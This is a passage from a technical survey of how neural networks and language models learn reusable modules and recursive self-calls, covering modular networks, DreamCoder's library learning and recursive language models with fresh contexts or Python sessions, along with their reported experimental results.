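Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must send both pairs of numbers to the same weights and the results to different places. It has to learn this routing with the same kind of weights that do the adding, so a second adder is easier to learn. NPI avoids the problem because its designers supplied the routing as pointers.

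### Choosing among built-in modules

Designers can also build the modules into the network and let training decide what each one does. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, used layers that contain several small networks and a controller that selects one or more of them for each input. Nobody labels the correct selection, so training treats it as a hidden variable, as Neural Program Lattices do with calls. It alternates between two steps:

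1. **Choose.** For each example in a batch, the controller proposes several selections. Training keeps the best of these and the previous selection, judged by how probable the correct output and the selection itself are.
2. **Learn.** With the selections fixed, training adjusts the modules to produce the correct outputs and the controller to predict the selections. It does this many times before it chooses again.

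The many learning steps guard against module collapse, in which the controller uses only a few modules. A module that the controller selects slightly more often gets more training and improves faster, which makes it an even better choice, so the other modules never catch up.

The method worked perfectly on an artificial task with two kinds of input, each requiring its own transformation. Each of the two modules learned one transformation, and the controller always picked the right module. Kirsch and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a standard collection of English text. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words its prediction is spread across, so lower values are better.

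| Modules used at each step | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One of 15, chosen by this method | 229.7 |
| One of 15, chosen with REINFORCE | 240.8 |
| The same one every time | 247.4 |
| The same three every time | 241.3 |
| Three of 15, chosen by this method | 246.5 |

Choosing one module well was better than always using three, but choosing three of 15 was worse. Some modules specialised in recognisable contexts, such as numbers, beginnings of sentences or the word "the". On an image classification task, the modules raised accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the controller had adapted to irrelevant details of the training images.

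These modules specialise in different inputs. Training can therefore divide up work, but a module that recognises numbers in text is very different from a procedure that a program can call.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, by Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), provides a larger test. They generated data from 2 to 32 known rules, each a different way to combine the inputs, and told the learner which rule applied to each example. They also gave it as many modules as there were rules, and unlimited data. Then they trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

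| Model | How it selects a module |
|---|---|
| Single network | No modules |
| Ordinary modular network | Learns to select from the input and the rule's label |
| Label-only network | Learns to select from the rule's label alone |
| Oracle | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

The oracle usually did best, especially with many rules, and it learned faster. So the right division was useful, and the modular networks could have represented it, but training didn't find it. Ordinary modular networks did only slightly better than a single network. Some of their modules did nothing and others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules increased. The label-only networks did somewhat better but had the same problems.

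These failures must come from the search itself, because the label identifies the rule and the data are unlimited, which leaves little uncertainty about the right division. One likely reason is that untrained modules are interchangeable, so the controller at first has no basis for choosing between them. Gaunt and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only one untrained network per task.

### Arithmetic in five languages

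In *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*, Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018) let a network learn both its modules and how to combine them. Their Compositional Recursive Learner received arithmetic expressions written in one of five languages and had to give the last digit of the result in another. In one example, the input was 0 − 6 + 1 + 7 × 3 × 6 − 3 + 7 − 7 × 7 in Pig Latin, and the correct answer was "seis", Spanish for six.

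The learner has two kinds of module. A reducer turns three neighbouring symbols, such as "7 × 3", into one, and a translator changes every symbol in the expression in the same way. At each step, a controller either stops or chooses a module and, if the module is a reducer, where to apply it. The controller learns from a reward for the final answer, minus a small penalty for each step. The modules learn by gradient descent from the error in that answer. Training doesn't specify which steps to take, or that multiplication comes before addition.

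Despite its name, the system is a loop in the sense used here, because it keeps no stack of unfinished calls. The expression itself stores the remaining work and gets shorter with each reduction.

Chang and colleagues trained the learner on 46,200 expressions with two to five numbers, covering 20 of the 25 pairs of languages, and tested it on the other five pairs. On expressions with ten numbers, it did much better than an ordinary recurrent network, which failed even with ten times as much training data. With 100 numbers, the learner was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Such an expression takes 99 reductions, so if errors are independent and never cancel out, each reduction must be correct about 99.5% of the time.

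The learner discovered what each module should calculate, but the designers had decided that a reducer always replaces three symbols with one, which is already the right size for a single operation. They also hid the target language from the modules so that no module could solve the whole task alone. They introduced longer expressions gradually, and the learner generalised less well when they didn't. Chang and colleagues say that a major challenge for future work is to find the division without ordering the expressions by length or adding task-specific constraints.

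### Building a library by compression

The systems so far store their modules as network weights. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, searched for subprograms written as ordinary code. DreamCoder starts with a set of basic functions and a list of tasks, most of which consist of a few input-output examples. It then repeats three phases:

1. **Search.** It looks for a program that solves each task, trying the most probable programs first. A neural network estimates the probabilities from the task's examples.
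2. **Compress.** It looks for pieces of code that several solutions have in common, and adds the most useful ones to a library as new functions.
3. **Practise.** It trains the neural network on solved tasks and on new tasks that it makes up by running random programs from the library.

The second phase creates the subprograms. If $L$ is the library and $\rho$ ranges over the ways to rewrite the program found for task $x$, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

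$$-\log P(L) + \sum_x \min_{\rho}\big[-\log P(x \mid \rho)\,P(\rho \mid L)\big]$$

The first term is the length of the library, and the second is the total length of the programs when they use it. Suppose three programs contain the same eight-symbol piece of code, which takes 24 symbols if written out each time. As a library function, it takes 11: eight for the definition and one for each use. A piece that occurs only once would take nine symbols in the library instead of eight, so it stays in the program. The objective therefore favours reuse, whereas the training objective for the networks of Csordás and colleagues did not penalise learning a second adder.

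The part that programs share is often visible only after they are rewritten. For example, one early program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. After rewriting, both contain "map", a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. There are about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite these programs within the limit that Ellis and colleagues set. They designed a data structure that stores all these rewrites compactly, so the computer can search them in minutes.

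On list problems, DreamCoder trained on 109 tasks and added about 20 functions to its library. It learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written with only the original functions, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

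A larger library gives the search more options at each step, but it also shortens the programs, so there are fewer sequences to search. With ten options per call, there are $10^{32}$ sequences of 32 calls, compared with about 24 million sequences of five calls with 30 options each. The neural network reduces the number further by ruling out unlikely options.

Ellis and colleagues also tested the system on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. It solved 3.7% of them before training and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. With the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%. The best competitor solved 82.4%, using a different hand-written set of functions for each problem.

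Both compression and the neural network contributed to these results. When the tasks were to draw figures or build block towers, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while versions missing either component solved at most 60%. When Ellis and colleagues stored whole solutions in the library without looking for common parts, the system also solved fewer problems. Across all the subject areas, systems with deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, tended to solve more tasks.

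In a final experiment, DreamCoder had to build recursive functions from only a few basic functions of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and an operator that lets a function call itself. It solved all 20 tasks, which were typical of a first programming course, after about five days on 64 processors. Its library included "fold", which combines a list into a single value, and "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value, and it built its other recursive functions from these two. Unlike NPI's successors, DreamCoder learned where to use self-calls without traces or a special reward.

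### How much structure a learner needs from outside

These experiments could mean either that modules emerge when the tasks are varied enough and training favours reuse, or that someone has to supply the structure.

Some newer results support the first reading. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that regularisation motivated by the effects of random noise leads networks to form separate modules. When the modular part of the network had enough layers, each module learned one of the functions that made up the task, apart from a scaling factor. With fewer layers, the rest of the network computed part of these functions.

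He and Wu's experiments fit the second reading. They designed their network's memory according to their theory, deciding in advance how the network could store and find information, and trained only the controller. They trained it on strings of at most five symbols and then gave the network a larger memory, after which it reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

*THEIA* (2026) shows that hand-built modules may not be the part of the structure that matters. It describes a network with four specialised parts for three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. The network still worked on longer inputs when these parts were replaced with less specialised networks and the rest of the system was kept, including a step that forces intermediate results into discrete values. A tuned transformer without the four parts also continued to work on longer inputs. This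 agrees with earlier evidence that a small number of possible states can make a network reliable on long inputs, whether or not it has subprograms.

For networks that learn only from answers, the evidence favours the second reading. Mittal and colleagues conclude from their failed searches that such networks need additional built-in preferences, but these could include a training pressure like the one in the first reading. The two readings therefore differ mainly on how specific the supplied structure must be.

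DreamCoder is the best evidence that a system can learn to divide programs into modules from quite general guidance. Its designers supplied a programming language in which functions can be defined and called, a set of basic functions and a preference for short code. They did not specify which functions belonged in the library, but they chose the tasks, and the easier list problems prepared DreamCoder for sorting. With sorting as its only task, it would have had to find a sorting program of 32 calls to the basic functions directly.

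## Language models that call themselves

DreamCoder had to find its subprograms before it could reuse them, but a language model can already do many small tasks when a prompt describes them. For such a model, a subprogram can be a few words of text. Several systems therefore let a language model write a subproblem, solve it in a fresh context (the text that the model can read at one time), and return only the answer to the original context.

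### A fresh context for every call

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes the simplest version of a language model that calls itself. In an ordinary language model, everything the model writes stays in its context. A recursive model can also call itself by writing a subproblem between two special markers, or return by writing an answer between two others. A fixed routine outside the network then updates a stack of contexts, and the model reads only the top one.

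Suppose the stack holds the contexts $s_1, \dots, s_k$. If the model has extended the top context to a text $y$ followed by a call with subproblem $q$, or followed by a return with answer $a$, the new stack is

$$\text{call: } [s_1, \dots, s_{k-1},\, y,\, q] \qquad\qquad \text{return: } [s_1, \dots, s_{k-2},\, s_{k-1}a]$$

A call keeps the caller's text and puts $q$ on top as the whole prompt of a new context. A return deletes the top context, including all its working, and adds the answer to the end of the caller's text. For the expression 3 × (2 + (4 − 1)), the stack could develop like this:

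```
Event                    Stack of contexts, active one last
Start                    [3 × (2 + (4 − 1)) =]
Write "3 ×", then call   [... = 3 ×]  [2 + (4 − 1) =]
Write "2 +", then call   [... = 3 ×]  [... = 2 +]  [4 − 1 =]
Return 3                 [... = 3 ×]  [... = 2 + 3]
Return 5                 [... = 3 × 5]
Return 15                finished
```

Each part of this design has a counterpart in NPI:

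| NPI | Recursive model |
|---|---|
| Hidden state reset to zero at every call | A new context that starts with only the subproblem |
| Call stack of hidden states, programs and arguments | Stack of contexts |
| Program embedding and arguments | The text of the subproblem |
| One controller for all programs | One language model for all subproblems |
| Result left on the scratch pad | Answer added to the caller's text |

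NPI's controller always receives an input of the same size, but a language model's new context contains whatever the caller wrote, which may be nearly as long as the original problem, and the context grows as the model works. A new context therefore resembles those the model saw in training only if the model divides the problem into pieces of a familiar size.

### Long solutions in a short window

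Lee and Kim (2023), in *Recursion of Thought*, trained an early version of such a system. To add 408 and 351, their model uses five contexts:

```
408 + 351:   8 + 1 gives 9,  40 + 35 gives 75,  answer 759
  8 + 1:     answer 9
  40 + 35:   0 + 5 gives 5,  4 + 3 gives 7,     answer 75
    0 + 5:   answer 5
    4 + 3:   answer 7
```

The model can also mark its last subproblem as a tail call, whose answer becomes the caller's own.

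Training was fully supervised, with hand-written procedures such as school arithmetic supplying the correct subproblems for every context. Trained this way, GPT-3 was almost perfect on all eight arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, including 48-digit addition and 16-digit multiplication. A transformer with only 536,000 weights could do 64-digit addition and 32-digit multiplication.

Small models that wrote the same steps in a single context were also nearly perfect, as long as the steps fit in the window. Recursion helped by keeping each context from becoming too long.

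The experiments did not test problems longer than those in training, and Lee and Kim report that a model trained on 8-digit multiplication cannot do 16-digit multiplication. They attribute this to the transformer architecture. Their way of dividing the problem probably also contributes, because the call for 40 + 35 passes on all the remaining digits, so a longer sum starts with a prompt longer than any in training. NPI's recursive ADD instead leaves the digits on the scratch pad and reads them one column at a time.

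Lee and Kim also tried to get the same behaviour from GPT-3 by prompting alone. One problem can contain thousands of subproblems, so the model must solve each one correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and GPT-3 did not reach that accuracy with prompting.

### What a stack of contexts can compute

Lee and Kim showed in practice that calls save context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves how much they can save in principle. Let $S(n)$ be the maximum length of any one context for an input of length $n$, with $S(n)$ at least $n$. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the results are:

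| Organisation of the work | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One growing context | At most those that take $S(n)^2$ steps of computation |
| Calls up to a fixed depth | Those that need $S(n)$ units of memory |
| Calls to any depth | Those that take $2^{O(S(n))}$ steps of computation |

A model that can call itself only to a fixed depth is no more powerful than one that works in a single context and regularly replaces it with a summary. Calls without a fixed depth limit are more powerful, and the paper proves that no more elaborate control system can do better with the same limit on context length.

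The proof simulates a Turing machine without storing its tape. To find the machine's state after step 1,000, the model calls itself to get the state and the symbol being read after step 999, then applies the machine's rule. Those calls make further calls for step 998, and so on back to the start, where the input contains the answer. Each context holds only the input, a step number and perhaps a position on the tape. A number as large as $2^{S}$ takes about $S$ binary digits to write, so the contexts stay short even when the computation is exponentially long.

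This construction saves context but takes far more time, because the model solves the same subproblems repeatedly. The number of calls at least doubles with every simulated step, so 100 steps would take more than $10^{30}$ calls. Storing earlier answers would avoid much of the repetition, but the basic model does not store them. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

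Recursion also cannot shorten the input itself. If the answer is somewhere in a text too long for one context, a recursive model first needs a way to reach the part that contains it.

### Learning a search from a solver

The paper's experiments, like those of Lee and Kim, used full supervision. An ordinary program solved each problem, and its steps became training examples. Each example paired the active context with the text that should come next.

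One task was to decide whether conditions such as "either Alice joins or Carol does not" can all hold at once. The recursive procedure assumes that Alice joins, simplifies the conditions and calls itself on what remains. If the call returns "no", the procedure assumes that she doesn't join and tries again. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on puzzles with up to 30 conditions. In this task, every context also included the original puzzle.

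| Model | 4 to 19 conditions | 20 to 30 conditions | 31 to 50 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion weights | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column covers sizes larger than those used in training. A score of 64% on 100 puzzles is better than guessing, but a model that had fully learned the procedure would score close to 100%. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because the larger models received only a prompt, with no training on the solver's steps.

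The experiment with Go on a four-by-four board is a fairer comparison, because the same small transformer learned the same searches in three formats. The test searches were about ten times longer than those in training. The model reproduced 38.5% of them without an error when it used fresh contexts, and 1.0% when the whole search was one text. In the third format, which used one context but deleted finished subproblems, it reproduced 5.6%. Fresh contexts also hide the callers' unfinished work, which probably explains much of the difference between 5.6% and 38.5%.

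These scores somewhat overstate how well all three formats work, because the model received the correct earlier text at every step. The researchers also let the models run unaided, but only on positions like those in training. In that test, 96.9% of the recursive searches were valid and reached the right result, compared with 81.6% for the single text and 90.6% for the format with deletions.

### Why hiding the caller's text helps

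*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tests this explanation by training two six-layer transformers on the same runs of a program. The program evaluates nested expressions, such as "add 1 to the square of double 2", and gives the last digit of the result. One transformer read the full text of the run so far, and the other read only the active context. The table shows how often each transformer's final answer was right on runs of different lengths.

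| Length, relative to the training limit of 595 tokens | Active context only | Complete text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A random guess at a digit would be right 10% of the time. The two formats produce different numbers of training examples, but both models were nearly perfect up to the training limit, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the collapse.

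The researchers suspected that the complete text offers shortcuts, so they planted some to test this. In one set of training runs, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The model with the complete text scored 100% on new runs of this kind. When the two values no longer matched, it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7% of the time. The planted value never appeared in the other model's active context, and that model still got 87.3% right. In another set, the answer could be read off from whether it stood at an odd or even position in the text, and the result was similar.

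This supports Cai and colleagues' suspicion that networks pick up irrelevant features of their training examples. They can do so even when they have the capacity to learn the right rule. The paper proves that a transformer reading the complete text can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights. But training tends to produce simple rules, and a shortcut may be simpler than the correct procedure.

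A fresh context also allows a guarantee like the one Cai and colleagues' verification sets provide. If a longer run contains only contexts that the model already continues correctly, the model will complete that run correctly too. The guarantee does not cover new contexts, and accuracy in the experiment fell in the longest runs, where some contexts were longer than any in training.

### A recursive procedure without fresh contexts

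The Tower of Hanoi experiments in *To Infinity and Beyond* seem to support the opposite conclusion. The paper gives recurrent networks and transformers a memory that holds the problem and whatever the model writes, with pointers that the model can move and read. This resembles NPI without subprogram calls. Trained on detailed traces of additions with up to five digits, an LSTM and the state space model Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Two transformers trained on the same traces did not generalise in this way.

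For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers wrote traces for two procedures. The iterative one alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. The recursive one builds the solution for n disks from the solution for n − 1 disks. The table shows the largest puzzle each network solved more than 5% of the time, using the best of several random starting points.

| Network | Iterative, trained on up to 8 disks | Recursive, trained on up to 7 disks |
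|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| LSTM | 8 disks (100%) | 9 disks (83%) |
| GRU, another recurrent network | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Mistral-style transformer | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (87%) |
| Pythia transformer | 8 disks (100%) | 7 disks (100%) |

The researchers conclude that the recursive procedure generalised less well. This is clearly true for Mamba, but three of the other networks handled one or two more disks than in training with the recursive procedure, and no more than in training with the iterative one.

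The results also depended strongly on chance. All ten Mamba models trained on the iterative procedure predicted at least 99.75% of the tokens correctly for 12 disks, but the share of solutions that were entirely correct varied widely. A solution for 12 disks takes more than 385,000 tokens, and one wrong token makes it a failure. If errors were independent, a success rate of 49% would mean about two errors per million tokens.

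This is weak evidence against self-calls, because the recursive version made none. It wrote out the moves for one disk, then copied that list twice with the pillars renamed to get the moves for two disks, and so on. The network also kept its state throughout. AlphaNPI made real self-calls with a state reset and solved the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks after training on two.

The same work includes a recursive search that did generalise. The task was to find the value of a logical expression whose variables depend on other variables. The network looked up each variable in the text and recorded which variable it had been working on before, so that it could return to it. After training on problems with up to 10 variables and operations, Mamba solved 98% of those with 1,000. Keeping the unfinished work in an external memory was enough for the network to generalise here, without a fresh context.

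### Letting a computer run the steps

A language model can avoid doing long calculations itself by writing ordinary code for a computer to run. A correct addition program works on 3-digit and 3,000-digit numbers alike, because the interpreter carries out every step exactly, so errors do not build up. The model only has to write a correct program and supply the right data.

Supplying the data can be difficult. *To Infinity and Beyond* also tested Mamba with a calculator it could use once per problem. The model was perfect on five-digit sums but generalised little or not at all to longer ones. The calculator did the addition, but the model still had to copy both numbers into the command and the total into its answer. Its fixed-size state cannot hold numbers of unlimited length.

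Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid the copying by storing the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The language model is told how long the prompt is and how it begins, and then writes code to search it, cut it into pieces or loop over it. The code can also call a language model on any piece and store the answer in another variable. Only a short extract of what the code prints enters the main model's context. To count the questions in a long list that ask about a person, for example, the model might write:

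```
count = 0
for question in prompt.split("\n"):
    reply = ask_model("Does this ask about a person? " + question)
    if reply == "yes":
        count = count + 1
answer = count
```

The Python code reliably visits every line and keeps the count, while the language model classifies each question by what it is about. No simple program could do this classification, because people can ask about a person in endlessly many ways. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already combined code with language model calls, letting one code session open others for "fuzzy" subtasks and receive their answers.

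Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to explain the session to the larger models and encourage them to divide the work, without training them for this. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered its calls, so the system didn't strictly call itself. The scores below are percentages.

| Method | Questions about a code repository | Questions that combine several documents | Labelling items and combining the labels | The same for pairs of items |
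|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code with calls up to three deep | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the prompt outside the context, and calls added little. With Qwen3-Coder, using code without calls did slightly better on both tasks than using code with them. Calls mattered much more when the system had to judge nearly every item. Deeper calls clearly helped only on the pairs task, which has just 20 questions.

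The advantage over summaries is consistent with the theorem that shallow calls are no more powerful than summarising, because the theorem concerns an ideal summariser. A real one can discard details that turn out to matter. Python's variables also provide a memory that the theorem's recursive model lacks.

The prompts with many documents contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than the 272,000 that GPT-5 can read at once. This shows that the method works on very long inputs, but not that a model can learn how to divide the work on short inputs and apply that to long ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one small model, with 8 billion weights, on 1,000 successful runs by a much larger one. The small model's scores improved by a median of 28%, but the larger model had supplied the examples of how to divide the work.

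### Learning to divide the work from reward

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether a model can learn this division itself. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The training applied only to the main model's decisions, and the calls relied on what the model could already do.

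An ordinary transformer that read the whole prompt often scored higher on the short training tasks, but improved less on the long ones. When the model used code and calls, its performance on the long tasks rose almost in step with its performance in training. For two tasks, finding particular items in a long text and tracing paths through a graph, code without calls also generalised well, because the same short program works at any length. Labelling tasks again needed calls. The model learned to split the items into small batches, which the calls labelled about as accurately in long tasks as in short ones.

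Another system in the comparison could also delegate work, but not from within a program. It learned strategies that worked on short inputs but failed on longer ones, such as reading a fixed set of sections or writing out long lists itself. NPI's looping bubble sort failed in a similar way, because it had learned to compare once and go back.

Training with reward on the short tasks did not transfer well to unrelated tasks. On eight harder sets of problems, it raised Qwen3-30B's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the 22.6 the model scored when reading the prompts directly. After training, the model made calls in 35.8% of runs, down from 49.5%. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B's average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

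Demonstrations worked better. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples of each set, work out how to divide the problems, and write practice tasks that needed the same division. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 selected runs on these tasks, most of which covered only the main model's part. Its average rose to 58.5, and it made calls in 97.4% of runs instead of 43.2%. Reinforcement learning on the same practice tasks, without the demonstrations, reached 52.9. Most of the improvement therefore still depended on a division that the trained model had not worked out itself, though here it came from another language model rather than a person.

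The last experiment uses the same structure as ADD. The model had to solve four problems in order, with each solution unlocking the next problem. The natural recursive solution is to solve the current problem and then call a fresh copy of the whole system on the rest. The table shows how often two versions of Qwen3.8-27B solved all four problems.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | No instructions on recursion | Told to call itself | Trained to call itself |
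|---|---|---|---|
| Without the demonstrations | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| With the demonstrations | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

Without instructions, both versions worked through the problems in a single context. Telling them to call themselves made both worse, and training them to do so helped only the version that could already solve the individual problems reliably. That version solved 97.5% of the problems when given one at a time, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 90% of the sequences right. Self-calls recovered most of the loss from working in one context. The researchers did not test a loop that clears the context before each new problem, which might have worked just as well.
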